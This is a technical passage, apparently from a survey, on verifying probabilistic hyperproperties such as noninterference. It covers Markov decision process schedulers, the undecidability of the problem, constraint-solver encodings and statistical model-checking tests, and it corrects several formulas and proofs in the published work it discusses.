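With τ = 0.2, the race fails the conditional comparison but satisfies the implication. Limiting the conditional gap to τ requires testing the implication with τ/2. With m equally likely secrets, the divisor is m, so for 256 secrets even a complete leak would produce a gap of less than 0.004 in the implication test.

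If the secrets are not equally likely, adjusting τ does not help. Let h = 0 have probability 0.9, and let the program output l = 0 half the time whatever h is. Nothing leaks, but the two sides are 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. A real leak can also go undetected. If h = 0 has probability 0.6, and l = 0 has probability 0.4 given h = 0 and 0.1 given h = 1, both sides are 0.64 even though l depends on h.

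If the tester can set the secret, the simplest remedy is to fix it first and then draw runs. Wang and colleagues generated runs this way for a given secret key in their experiment on the chat server GabFeed, although the formula they state for it has the same implication. If the system draws the secret itself, one can write the conditional probability as a ratio, P^π₁(ψ_π₁ ∧ φ_π₁) / P^π₂(ψ_π₂), where ψ is the secret and φ is the output. Wang and colleagues' formula for probabilistic causation has this form.

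The mistake doesn't undermine their finding that the program with h = 0 or 1 leaks, since halving a gap can't create a violation. But it can hide one, so a verdict of "secure" is weaker than it looks. Their formula for the dining cryptographers uses "and" in place of "implies", which also halves the gap when the shared secret is a fair coin, so a pass with tolerance 0.05 allows a conditional gap of up to 0.1. In slides for a 2021 conference talk, Wang and colleagues put the output in the premise and the secret in the conclusion. The weights are then the probabilities of the outputs, which need not be equal even in a secure program.

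### Real-valued signals

*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) proposes HyperPSTL for systems such as engine controllers, whose quantities vary continuously, so that their runs have no natural steps. The logic has the same three constructions as HyperPCTL*, but its paths are signals in continuous time. It has no "next" operator, its "until" takes an interval of real time, and a label can be a condition on a measured value, such as "the error is below 5 per cent". It omits quantifiers over states because these systems can have infinitely many states. One example requires two random runs of a Toyota engine controller with uncertain parameters to reach the desired ratio of air to fuel within a time δ of each other, with probability at least 1 − ε. Another nests probabilities to express whether one server in a network tends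 to overload before another. The example illustrating the semantics wrongly states that one probability exceeds another by more than 0.05. The values given are 0.633 and 0.865, so the formula is false unless the two terms are swapped. *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Real-Valued Signals* (2022) applies a prototype for a related logic, HPSTL, to three side-channel attacks. The prototype is built into the existing statistical model checker Uppaal SMC.

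## What changes when some choices are not random?

The race between two threads has definite probabilities only because we assumed a fair scheduler. If an attacker can influence which thread runs next, or if a choice represents a user's input, there may be no probability to assign. Markov decision processes (MDPs) model such systems. In each state an MDP offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler is a rule that picks the actions. It turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so the logics from the previous sections apply.

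A property can hold under one scheduler and fail under another. Ábrahám and colleagues give the example of an MDP with a secret h, a public output l and two actions, one of which leaks h. Suppose that action α produces l = 1 with probability 3/4 for h = 0 and 1/4 for h = 1, and that action β produces it with probability 1/2 in both cases:

| Scheduler | Pr(l = 1) for h = 0 | Pr(l = 1) for h = 1 | Noninterference |
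|---|---|---|---|
| always β | 1/2 | 1/2 | holds |
| always α | 3/4 | 1/4 | fails |
| α if h = 0, β if h = 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | fails |

A requirement therefore has to state whether it concerns all schedulers or only some. Requiring a property to hold for all schedulers is strong, because a scheduler's choices may depend on the state, which includes the secret h. Suppose that α produced l = 1 with probability 1/2 and β with probability 1/3, whatever the value of h. Neither action leaks h by itself, but a scheduler that picks α when h = 0 and β when h = 1 does. If no real attacker can base the choice on h, reporting this leak is a false alarm.

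### Memory and randomness

A memoryless scheduler looks only at the present state, while a scheduler with memory can also use the history of the run. A deterministic scheduler always settles on one action, while a randomised one may draw the action at random. In another example from Ábrahám and colleagues, action α leads from s₀ to s₁ and action β stays in s₀. The probability of ever reaching s₁ can take these values:

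| | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| With memory | 0 or 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

A deterministic scheduler either takes α at some point or never does, so the run reaches s₁ with probability 1 or 0. A memoryless randomised scheduler that gives α a positive probability does so at every step, so the run reaches s₁ with probability 1. For a probability of 1/2, a scheduler has to toss a fair coin at the first step, take α on heads, and take β forever on tails.

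PCTL doesn't need such schedulers. It compares one probability with a bound, so only the largest and smallest values matter, and deterministic memoryless schedulers attain both. A hyperproperty can also depend on the values in between. For example, the claim "under every scheduler, the probability of reaching s₁ differs from 1/2" is true for three of the four classes in the table and false for the fourth. If a checker considers only deterministic memoryless schedulers, any counterexample it finds to such a universal claim is genuine, but if it finds none, the claim may still be false for other schedulers.

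### HyperPCTL with schedulers

Ábrahám and colleagues extend HyperPCTL to MDPs by putting quantifiers over schedulers in front of the quantifiers over states. With σ for a scheduler and s for a state, the formula from the worked example on Markov chains becomes

∀σ.∀s(σ).∀s′(σ). (init_s ∧ init_s′) ⇒ P(◇a_s) = P(◇a_s′).

Both runs here follow the same scheduler. A formula with two scheduler variables lets each run follow its own, which is useful when the open choices represent a secret. For example, a careless implementation of RSA encryption takes longer for some bits of the key than for others. If the actions are the key bits, each key corresponds to a scheduler, and the formula requires the readings of a timer running alongside the encryption to have the same distribution for any two keys.

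An existential quantifier over schedulers can express a design problem, such as simulating a die with a fair coin. If each action leads to two possible successor states with probability 1/2 each, a scheduler is a complete protocol. The published formula for this task has the form ∃σ.∀s(σ).∃s′(σ). (init_s ∧ init_s′) ⇒ …, where the omitted part compares the probabilities of the six faces. As printed, it is true for every protocol, because choosing an s′ without the label "init" makes the premise false. The condition on s′ belongs after the arrow, and the starting states of the die and the coin protocol need different labels.

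### Why no algorithm decides every case

Ábrahám et al. and Dimitrova et al. each prove that checking their logic on MDPs is undecidable in general. Both proofs use an undecidable problem about probabilistic Büchi automata. Such an automaton reads an infinite sequence of letters and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether some sequence gives it a positive probability of visiting an accepting state infinitely often.

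This becomes a question about an MDP if the scheduler picks the letters. An ordinary scheduler could choose each letter based on the state that the automaton has just reached, but the original question is about a sequence fixed in advance. A hyperproperty can express this restriction by requiring all runs under the scheduler to have the same sequence of letters. Deciding whether any such scheduler has a positive probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often would solve the undecidable problem. In Dimitrova and colleagues' proof, the scheduler needs unlimited memory to follow an arbitrary sequence but doesn't need randomness, so excluding randomised schedulers would not make the problem decidable.

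Excluding memory as well makes the problem decidable, since a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless schedulers. But an MDP with 20 states and three actions in each already has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. For formulas with one existential scheduler quantifier, Ábrahám and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of states. One can therefore verify a proposed scheduler in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method of finding one.

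### Searching with a constraint solver

Instead of trying schedulers one by one, Ábrahám and colleagues translate the whole question into constraints for the solver Z3:

1. For each state, a variable stands for the action that the scheduler picks there.
2. For each list of states and each part of the formula, further variables stand for truth values and probabilities.
3. Conditional equations connect them. If the scheduler picks certain actions, the probabilities must satisfy the linear equations of the resulting Markov chain.
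4. A state that loops to itself and never reaches the target would give the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. The encoding therefore allows a positive probability only if a chain of states with steadily decreasing "distance" variables leads to the target.
5. "For every state" becomes a long "and", and "for some state" a long "or".

For an existential scheduler quantifier, any solution contains a scheduler that satisfies the formula. For a universal quantifier, the algorithm encodes the negation, so a solution contains a counterexample.

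The prototype, which HyperProb later replaced, had these total running times on a laptop:

| Case study | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1-bit key | 24 | 46 | 6 s |
| Encryption, 3-bit key | 112 | 274 | 2,586 s |
| Largest password comparison | 140 | 302 | 5,079 s |
| Race, secrets 0 and 15 | 35 | 83 | 1,667 s |
| Die, fewest open choices | 20 | 158 | 2,273 s |
| Die, most open choices | 20 | 404 | 59,785 s |

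The prototype found the timing leak in the encryption program and a correct protocol for the die. But the analysis took 43 minutes for a three-bit key, and real RSA keys have thousands of bits. In the die example, adding more choices raised the time from 38 minutes to almost 17 hours, while the number of states stayed at 20.

### PHL: one method to prove, another to refute

PHL, Dimitrova and colleagues' logic, can restrict the schedulers under comparison by a condition on their runs. One of their examples has two robots heading for the same place in a warehouse, where a scheduler is a joint plan for both:

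∀σ₁.∀σ₂. (∀π₁:σ₁.∀π₂:σ₂. □(move1_π₁ ↔ move1_π₂)) ⇒ P(◇(goal1_σ₁ ∧ ¬goal2_σ₁)) − P(◇(goal1_σ₂ ∧ ¬goal2_σ₂)) ≤ ε.

The notation π₁:σ₁ means a run π₁ under scheduler σ₁. If robot 1 makes the same moves under both plans, its chance of being at the goal without robot 2 may differ by at most ε between them. The premise covers every pair of runs, so it is true only if robot 1 follows one fixed sequence of moves. The formula therefore does not constrain plans in which robot 1 reacts to chance events.

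For formulas of this shape, Dimitrova and colleagues propose two incomplete methods. The first builds the self-composition, removes combinations of runs that violate the premise, and computes the maximum value of the probability expression over all joint schedulers. A joint scheduler picks the actions for all copies and may use the state of one copy when choosing for another. It can reproduce any set of separate schedulers, so if the maximum is within the bound, the formula is true.

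The maximum over joint schedulers can be higher than separate schedulers can achieve. Suppose each copy flips a fair coin and its scheduler then names a side. With separate schedulers, the side named in copy 1 matches the coin in copy 2 with probability 1/2. A joint scheduler can read the coin in copy 2 and match it every time, so the maximum is 1 and this method can't confirm the correct bound of 1/2.

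The second method looks for a counterexample. A synthesis tool generates deterministic schedulers with at most b memory states that satisfy the premise. A model checker then computes the probabilities on the resulting Markov chain. If the probabilities are within the bound, the synthesis tool excludes these schedulers and generates new ones.

| Method | Result | Verdict on "for all schedulers" |
|---|---|---|
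| Joint scheduler | maximum respects the bound | true |
| Joint scheduler | maximum exceeds the bound | none |
| Bounded synthesis | violating schedulers found | false |
| Bounded synthesis | none found with b memory states | none |

Raising b step by step still leaves some instances on which neither of the two methods ever reaches a verdict. If every instance eventually got a verdict from one of them, running both side by side would decide the problem, which is undecidable.

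Dimitrova and colleagues implemented only the search for counterexamples. With ε = 0.25, it found a violation of the robot requirement on every grid they tried. For two robots and MDPs of up to 625 states, this took five to seven attempts and less than three minutes. With three robots on a small grid, it took nine attempts. Synthesis took 460 seconds in the last attempt, while checking a Markov chain never took much more than half a second.

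### Comparisons that remain tractable

Many useful requirements only compare or add probabilities that each concern a single run, so they don't need self-composition once the scheduler is fixed. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025) gives algorithms for single comparisons between probabilities of reaching certain states. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) also covers conjunctions of such comparisons, as well as events that recur infinitely often.

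Von Neumann's way of getting a fair result from a biased coin illustrates the method. You flip the coin twice, return the first result if the two differ, and start again if they agree. Suppose a scheduler chooses the probability of a 0 for each flip, between 0.59 and 0.61. The algorithm assigns a reward of 1 for ending with "01" and −1 for ending with "10". The expected reward is the difference between the probabilities of these two endings, and standard methods find its maximum and minimum over all schedulers.

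In the worst case, a scheduler uses 0.61 for the first flip and 0.59 for the second, so each round gives "01" with probability 0.61 · 0.41 = 0.2501 and "10" with probability 0.39 · 0.59 = 0.2301. The final result is 0 with probability 0.2501/0.4802, or about 0.521. The gap between the probabilities of the two results is about 0.042, so Gerlach and colleagues' tool rejects exact equality and accepts a tolerance of 0.1.

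We can decide whether some scheduler makes two probabilities equal by checking whether the smallest difference between them, over all schedulers, is at most 0 and the largest is at least 0. If so, a scheduler can make them equal by tossing a suitably biased coin at the start to choose which extreme to follow. This again needs memory and randomness. Restricting the search to deterministic memoryless schedulers, which made HyperPCTL decidable, makes several of these equality questions NP-hard.

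With general schedulers, the running time for single comparisons is exponential only in the number of different target sets. Noninterference on one final output value is an easy case because it has only one target set, compared from two starting states. If runs can never leave a target set once they reach it, the algorithm takes polynomial time even with several target sets.

Recurring events matter in a protocol where processes on a ring pass tokens to random neighbours and tokens that meet merge. The usual requirement is that a single token remains with probability 1. A faulty ring also satisfies this if the token gets stuck at a process that never passes it on. Gerlach and colleagues instead require all processes to have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often, which the faulty ring violates. They report that, on benchmarks that fit the fragment, their prototype is orders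 of magnitude faster than tools for the general logics. The fragment cannot express requirements that link runs step by step, such as "both runs always visit s at the same time".

### Sampling schedulers

All the methods so far need an explicit model. In *Lightweight Verification of Hyperproperties*, Dobe, Schupp and colleagues extend the statistical model checker PLASMA to HyperLTL formulas on MDPs. As in HyperPCTL*, a probability replaces the quantifiers over traces. They ask whether there are schedulers σ₁, …, σₘ such that m runs, one from each, satisfy the formula with probability at least θ. To test a requirement on all schedulers, they search for schedulers that violate it.

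A scheduler with memory would need an entry for every possible history, which is far too much to store, so PLASMA represents each scheduler by a single number, the seed. Whenever a run reaches a choice, the tool hashes the seed together with the history, and the resulting number determines the action. This number looks random, but the same seed and history always produce the same action. A separate generator draws the system's random steps.

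With a budget of 5,000 and θ = 0.1, the tool first samples 500 combinations of schedulers and ten sets of runs for each. It may stop here if the overall share of successes is high enough, since an average above θ means at least one combination is above θ. Otherwise it drops combinations with no successes, tests the rest on new runs, and repeatedly keeps the better half.

The results varied by case study:

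- **Dining cryptographers.** The tool handled 15 participants, about 10¹¹ states, in roughly seven seconds. As expected, it found violations for groups of 4 and 8 and none for 7 and 15. However, the formula concerns only the parity of the announcements, which shows whether a member paid and not which one. These results therefore say little about anonymity.
- **Two robots.** On a 10 × 10 grid with about 257,000 states, the tool found plans with interference of probability at least 0.2. At 0.5 it ran for almost three hours without a verdict.
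- **Password checkers on a microcontroller.** Each seed produced a password guess. For a checker that stops at the first wrong digit, the tool found that the guess with more correct digits took longer with probability at least 0.25. After the addition of a random delay of up to 10 microseconds, it found no leak at the 0.1 level. But the formula compares two single runs, and an attacker could average out much of the delay over many measurements.

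Failing to find a bad scheduler is only weak evidence that none exists. Dobe and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also write that the original property is true if its negation is false. That inference requires the negation to be false, which a failed search doesn't establish. The 1 per cent error limits in their experiments apply only to tests on the schedulers the tool sampled.

Suppose one combination in 10,000 is bad and violates the requirement with probability 0.1. The chance that 500 samples include a bad combination is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. Even then, there is a 0.9¹⁰ chance, about 35 per cent, that the bad combination's first ten runs all look harmless and the tool drops it. The search therefore has only about a 3 per cent chance of getting past its first stage with a bad combination. If an attack requires a particular choice between two actions at each of 20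 points, only about one scheduler in a million carries it out. An attacker who understands the system can construct that scheduler directly, whereas 500 random seeds would miss it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

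## How does a sampling checker decide a formula?

The simplest formula for a sampling checker to decide is P^(π₁,…,πₙ)(φ) > p, where φ contains no further probability operator. If φ concerns a limited number of steps, the checker can draw n runs of that length and check whether φ is true of them. Each tuple of n runs is one sample, which is a success if φ is true and a failure otherwise. Wang and colleagues decide the formula with Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which draws samples until the evidence is strong enough instead of fixing the sample size in advance.

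### The test for one probability

The user chooses a half-width ε around the threshold p. The interval from p − ε to p + ε is the indifference region, and the test has no error guarantee when the true probability lies in it. Outside the region, the test accepts a false formula with probability at most about α and rejects a true one with probability at most about β.

The checker compares the hypothesis that the probability of success is p − ε with the hypothesis that it is p + ε, the two edges of the region. It keeps a likelihood ratio L, which starts at 1 and measures how much more likely the samples are under the second hypothesis than under the first.

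1. Draw a new tuple of runs, independent of all earlier ones, and evaluate φ.
2. After a success, multiply L by (p + ε)/(p − ε). After a failure, multiply it by (1 − p − ε)/(1 − p + ε).
3. Accept the formula if L ≥ (1 − β)/α and reject it if L ≤ β/(1 − α). Otherwise return to step 1.

Software usually stores the logarithm of L so that it can add instead of multiply. The thresholds here are Wald's; those printed in the HyperPCTL* paper swap the two error limits. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the printed thresholds would give a false rejection rate of about 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The paper's experiments use α = β, so both versions give the same thresholds.

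For a short example, take the race between two threads with h = 0. It ends with l = 1 with probability 1/4 and with l = 2 with probability 3/4, so two independent runs agree on l with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. Suppose a checker that doesn't know this tests whether the probability of agreement exceeds 0.4, with ε = 0.2 and α = β = 0.01. The hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.6. A pair that agrees multiplies L by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a pair that disagrees multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The test stops when L reaches 99 or 1/99. One possible course is:

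| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same l? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| L | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 | 20.25 | 60.75 | 182.25 |

The checker accepts the formula after eight pairs, or sixteen runs.

If the true probability is 0.2, the checker wrongly accepts with probability at most 1/99. This is because every sequence of samples that ends in acceptance is at least 99 times as likely under 0.6 as under 0.2, and together these sequences have probability at most 1 under 0.6. The limit is slightly more than 1 per cent, and a threshold of 100 would make it exactly 1 per cent. If the true probability is below 0.2, successes are rarer and false acceptance is even less likely, so it is enough to test the two edges, 0.2 and 0.6.

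If the true probability lies inside the indifference region, the test still stops eventually, but either verdict is possible. The number of samples depends heavily on where the truth lies. For p = 0.5 and α = β = 0.01, Wald's approximations give these averages:

| True probability | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 144 | 1,440 |
| 0.6 | 570 | 5,740 |
| p + ε | 5,600 | 563,000 |
| 0.5 | 13,200 | 1,320,000 |

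A test with a fixed sample size would need about 13,500 samples for ε = 0.01, whatever the true probability. In a sequential test, reducing ε tenfold requires ten times as many samples if the true probability is far from the threshold, but a hundred times as many if it is at the edge of the indifference region.

### Several probabilities at once

A formula such as |P^π₁(φ₁) − P^π₂(φ₂)| < τ contains two unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues treat them as the coordinates of a point (x₁, x₂) and ask whether the point lies in a region D, which here is the diagonal band where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than τ.

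The indifference region becomes a margin around the edge of D, which the user sets by supplying a smaller region D₀ inside D and a larger region D₁ around D. The checker should accept the formula if the true point is in D₀ and reject it if the point is outside D₁. All three regions must be convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points. One can split a region that isn't convex into convex parts and add up the errors of the separate tests.

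Every point of D₀ should lie at least some fixed distance from everything outside D₁. Wang and colleagues require only a positive Hausdorff distance between D₀ and D₁, which is too weak. For a single probability, D₀ could run from 0.3 to 0.5 and D₁ from 0.2 to 0.5. Their Hausdorff distance is 0.1, but they share the edge at 0.5, where the test has no margin.

With one probability, each hypothesis is a single number. Here the edges are lines or curves, and the checker has to pick a point on each. After every round it computes the observed frequencies and proceeds as follows:

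- If the frequencies lie in D₀, it finds the point q outside D₁ under which the samples are most likely. It then finds the point r in D₀ that is hardest to distinguish from q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per sample when r is true. It accepts the formula if the samples are sufficiently more likely under r than under q.
- If the frequencies lie outside D₁, it first finds the point r in D₀ under which the samples are most likely, and then the point q outside D₁ that is hardest to distinguish from r. It rejects the formula if the samples are sufficiently more likely under q.
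- If the frequencies lie in the margin, it draws more samples.

Suppose that τ = 0.1, that D₀ allows a difference of at most 0.05, and that D₁ allows at most 0.15. After 100 runs for each probability, the frequencies are 0.30 and 0.50, which lie outside D₁. The point in D₀ that makes these frequencies most likely is about (0.373, 0.423), and the point outside D₁ that is hardest to distinguish from it is about (0.326, 0.476). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two points is 2.1, but the checker needs ln 99, or about 4.6, to reject the formula at α = β = 0.01. If the frequencies stayed the same, it would reject the formula after about 220 runs for each probability. Showing that two probabilities are equal up to a small τ can take far more runs, as the next section explains.

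### Hypotheses chosen from the data

Wald's argument requires two hypotheses that are fixed before sampling starts, but in the extension both depend on the observed frequencies and can change after every sample.

In a false acceptance, the true point lies outside D₁. Comparing r with the most likely rival q only makes acceptance harder, because the samples are at least as likely under q as under the true point. But r also depends on the data, which can make false acceptance more likely. For one fixed r, the likelihood ratio against the truth ever reaches 99 with probability at most 1/99. If the data can select one of two values for r, the two limits add up to 2/99. An edge of D₀ contains infinitely many values, so adding the limits gives no useful bound.

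Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't close this gap. They show that the log-likelihood ratio has a higher average at other points of D₀ than at r, and infer that it is also more likely to pass the threshold there. A higher average doesn't guarantee this. A quantity that is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has a higher average than one that is always 4, but it exceeds 3 only half the time. The proof also treats r and q as fixed, although they vary with the samples. They vary less in large samples, so the true error rate may be close to α, but the theorem doesn't establish this. With one probability and one threshold, each edge is a single point, so Wald's proof applies.

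Anytime-valid tests offer a repair. They rely on e-processes, which are running measures of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 while the hypothesis under test is true, whenever one stops. To test whether the unknown point lies in a region R, one can build an e-process like this:

1. Before each sample, predict the chance of success from the earlier samples alone.
2. Multiply together the probabilities that these predictions gave to the actual results.
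3. Divide by the highest probability that any point in R gives to all the results so far.

If the true point lies in R, the divisor is at least the true probability of the results. The ratio is therefore never larger than the ratio of the predicted probability to the true one, whose expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A checker can run one such process against D and another against D's complement, and stop when either reaches its limit. The checker doesn't need an indifference region, but it may run forever if the true point lies exactly on the edge of D.

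This method takes more samples because its predictions have to be learned from them. For the eight pairs in the table above, suppose the predicted chance of agreement is always (agreements so far + 1)/(pairs so far + 2). The final ratio is then 97 against the hypothesis that the true probability is at most 0.2, compared with 182 for the SPRT. It is only 2.7 against the hypothesis that the probability is at most 0.4, which leaves no margin at the threshold.

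### Four security case studies

Wang and colleagues ran their checker 100 times in each of 32 settings, with α = β = 0.01, and compared the verdicts with answers from exhaustive calculation or very large samples.

| Case study | Samples, ε = 0.01 | Samples, ε = 0.001 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak in the chat server GabFeed | 370–610 | 2,200–6,200 | 100 |
| Noninterference, 20 to 100 threads | 650–770 | 6,600–7,600 | 100 |
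| Dining cryptographers, 100 or 1,000 participants | 280–1,100 | not tested | 98–100 |
| Randomised cache | 110–1,200 | 1,000–11,000 | 99–100 |

In the GabFeed experiment, instrumented source code recorded execution times, and each run used a random public key. The checker found that the secret affects the chance of finishing within a given time. The noninterference program runs many threads under a fair scheduler, and the number of times each thread loops depends on a secret bit. With 100 threads, its Markov chain has at least 100! states, a number with 158 digits, but the checker found the violation with slightly fewer samples than it needed for 20 threads.

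The cache has 256 lines and serves a program with 1,024 blocks of memory. In a window of ten accesses, no misses is clearly more likely than exactly one, and the checker confirmed this with about 110 samples. In a window of 20 accesses, the two probabilities are closer, so the checker needed 600 to 1,200 samples at the same ε. Across all four studies, the slowest setting took 29 seconds on average.

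The two wrong verdicts for the dining cryptographers are not worrying, because a checker with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would make two or more errors in 100 runs about 26 per cent of the time. All 3,200 runs together produced three errors, far fewer than the roughly 32 that the limits would allow. But these experiments test the doubtful theorem only weakly. When ε fell tenfold, the number of samples typically rose about tenfold rather than a hundredfold, which indicates that the true probabilities were well away from the thresholds. A stricter test would put the true probabilities at the edges of D₀ and D₁.

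### The Clopper–Pearson method

A user may have no good reason to choose one ε over another. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a checker for HyperPSTL, their logic for real-valued signals, that assumes only that the true probability differs from the threshold p. The checker draws samples in batches. If the observed frequency is below p, its provisional verdict is that the true probability is also below p. It then uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate the chance of seeing so few successes if the true probability were p, and stops when that chance is below α. Clopper and Pearson introduced this calculation in 1934 for confidence intervals.

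The calculation is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Here the checker looks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable moment, which gives it more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose that p = 0.5, the true probability is 0.49, α = 0.01, and the checker looks after every sample. It stops with the wrong verdict in any of these cases:

- The first seven samples are all successes (probability 0.0068).
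- That doesn't happen, but ten of the first eleven are successes (0.0028).
- Neither happens, but twelve of the first fourteen are successes (0.0024).

The total is already 1.2 per cent after fourteen samples, and it keeps growing. If the true probability is close enough to 0.5, the error rate approaches one half. The proof of correctness does not account for this, because it applies the limit for a fixed sample size separately to each possible stopping time. One remedy is to use an e-process. Another is to check only after, say, 100, 200, 400 samples and so on, doubling each time, and to allow errors of α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on at successive checks.

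When a formula involves several probabilities, the checker finds a rectangular box inside D that contains the observed frequencies, then combines the coordinates' error levels. The published formula for combining them is wrong. If two coordinates each have an error level of 0.1, the combined level should be 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, but the published algorithm would stop as if the level were 0.01.

In the experiments, each setting met its error limit of 5 or 1 per cent over 100 repetitions. For the Toyota engine controller, the checker needed a few hundred pairs of runs to confirm that, with probability at least 0.99, two runs reach the desired air-fuel ratio within 0.20 seconds of each other. It needed fewer than 100 pairs to reject the same claim for 0.15 seconds, so the 99th percentile of the difference is between 0.15 and 0.20 seconds. Wang and colleagues later wrote that the SPRT is more efficient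 than confidence intervals, but neither paper compares the two methods on the same problem.

### A Bayesian test

Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, start from a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities. Their checker computes the Bayes factor, which is the average likelihood of the samples over points in D divided by the average over points outside D, with both averages weighted by the prior. It accepts the formula if this factor reaches 1/α and rejects it if the factor falls to β. Otherwise, it doubles the sample size.

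The case study has two robots that walk at random on a grid, starting from opposite corners. The formula states that they collide within K steps with probability at most 0.5. Das and Prabhakar used a uniform prior and compared their checker with their own implementation of the SPRT. These are average sample sizes over 50 runs with α = β = 0.01:

| Grid | K | Verdict | Bayesian | SPRT, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
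| 4 × 4 | 3 | true | 20 | 256 |
| 6 × 6 | 8 | true | 33 | 348 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | true | 12 | 225 |
| 10 × 10 | 8 | true | 8 | none after 30 minutes |
| 4 × 4 | 8 | false | 3,818 | 3,604 |

In the 10 × 10 grid, the robots start too far apart to meet within eight steps. After N pairs of runs without a collision, the Bayes factor is 2^(N+1) − 1, so it first exceeds 100 at six pairs. The table shows 8 because the sample size starts at 1 and doubles each time, going from 4 to 8.

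In such cases, the indifference region lies around the threshold, from 0.49 to 0.51. Each pair without a collision multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.51/0.49 in favour of the formula, so an ordinary SPRT would accept the formula after 115 pairs. Das and Prabhakar attribute the SPRT's failure to the indifference region, which they think always contains 0. Since the region does not contain 0 here, the timeouts probably come from the implementation.

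The savings in the other rows depend largely on the choice of ε. The SPRT with ε = 0.01 limits the error rate even when the true probability is 0.49 or 0.51. With ε = 0.2, it would also need only six pairs without a collision. The Bayesian error limits are averages over the prior and don't hold for each true probability. If the true probability is very close to 0.5, the Bayesian verdict can be wrong almost half the time. Das and Prabhakar claim in their correctness theorem that the limits hold for every model, but their test doesn't guarantee this. The Bayesian test had no advantage in the row with the false formula, where both methods needed thousands of samples. When Das and Prabhakar reduced both error limits to 0.001, the Bayesian test needed 8,786 samples there and the SPRT needed 6,144.

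The average limits still hold when the checker examines its data repeatedly, provided it adds new samples to its old ones. The Bayes factor is then a likelihood ratio between two fixed distributions, so Wald's argument applies. The published pseudocode, however, draws a new sample in each round, which gives each round its own chance of error. With this procedure, the "8" in the table would omit the seven pairs from earlier rounds.

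The choice of prior had a moderate effect on the number of samples needed. For a nested formula on the 8 × 8 grid, a prior that favoured high probabilities raised the average from 122 to 208. A later section covers Das and Prabhakar's method for nested formulas, along with the extra work that nesting requires.

### Using a run more than once

All these tests require independent samples. When a formula is about pairs of runs, each sample is a pair, and pairs that share a run are not independent. So 100 runs give 50 independent pairs. Pairing every run with every other would give 4,950, but one unusual run would then affect 99 of them.

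For the race with h = 0, the standard error of the observed share of agreeing pairs would be:

| Pairs from 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 separate pairs | 0.068 |
| All 4,950 pairs | 0.044 |
| All 4,950 pairs, if they were independent | 0.007 |

The middle row comes from a standard formula for averages over all pairs from m runs. Their variance is

(4(m − 2)·ζ₁ + 2·ζ₂) / (m(m − 1)).

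Here ζ₂ is the variance of the result for a single pair, which is 0.625 · 0.375 = 0.234, and ζ₁ measures how much the chance of agreement varies with the outcome of one run. A run that ends with l = 1 agrees with another run with probability 1/4, and a run that ends with l = 2 with probability 3/4, so ζ₁ = 0.047. Reusing runs helps, because the 4,950 pairs are as informative as about 123 independent ones. But an SPRT that counted all the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence about fortyfold.

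The simplest correction is to use each run in only one tuple, so that the SPRT applies unchanged. If the number of runs m is fixed in advance, the checker can instead average over all tuples of n runs and use a bound that Hoeffding proved in 1963. The bound gives the same guarantee as ⌊m/n⌋ independent tuples would, and the actual error is usually smaller.

One may also want to use one batch of runs for several probabilities, for example to compare ten secrets with the same baseline. The multidimensional SPRT doesn't allow this, because it multiplies the likelihoods as if the batches were independent. One can instead run ten separate tests, each with error limit α/10. The chance that at least one of them gives a wrong answer is then at most α, however strongly their results depend on one another.

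## How many samples does it take to show that two probabilities are equal?

No number of samples can show that two probabilities are exactly equal. Samples can show that the probabilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance τ, and the number of runs this takes grows roughly as 1/τ². A large difference takes far fewer runs to find, so a checker may expose a leak with a few hundred runs but need tens of thousands to rule out leaks of size τ or more.

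### Exact equality

The secure system built from the traces of the race ends with l = 1 with probability 1/2 for every secret. Suppose we alter it so that this probability becomes 1/2 + 10⁻⁹ for one secret. We can imitate the altered system by running the original and changing the output of one run in a billion on average. In a million runs, the two systems therefore produce different results with probability at most 0.001. A test that uses a million runs and accepts the original with probability 0.95 will accept the altered system with probability at least 0.949. More runs can reveal a smaller gap, but for any number of runs there is a gap too small for them to reveal.

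The SPRT has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues remark that its two hypotheses become identical if the half-width ε of the indifference region is 0. Every sample then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, so the test never stops.

Samples can refute exact equality, since enough of them will reveal any fixed gap, but failing to reject equality in a significance test does not prove it. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 and the tester draws 50 runs for each. A standard test at the 5 per cent level, with equality as its null hypothesis, detects the difference only about 17 per cent of the time. A tester who treated failure to reject as proof of equality would therefore certify a system with a gap of 0.1 about 83 per cent of the time. Smaller samples make a pass even more likely, so testers would have an incentive to collect less data.

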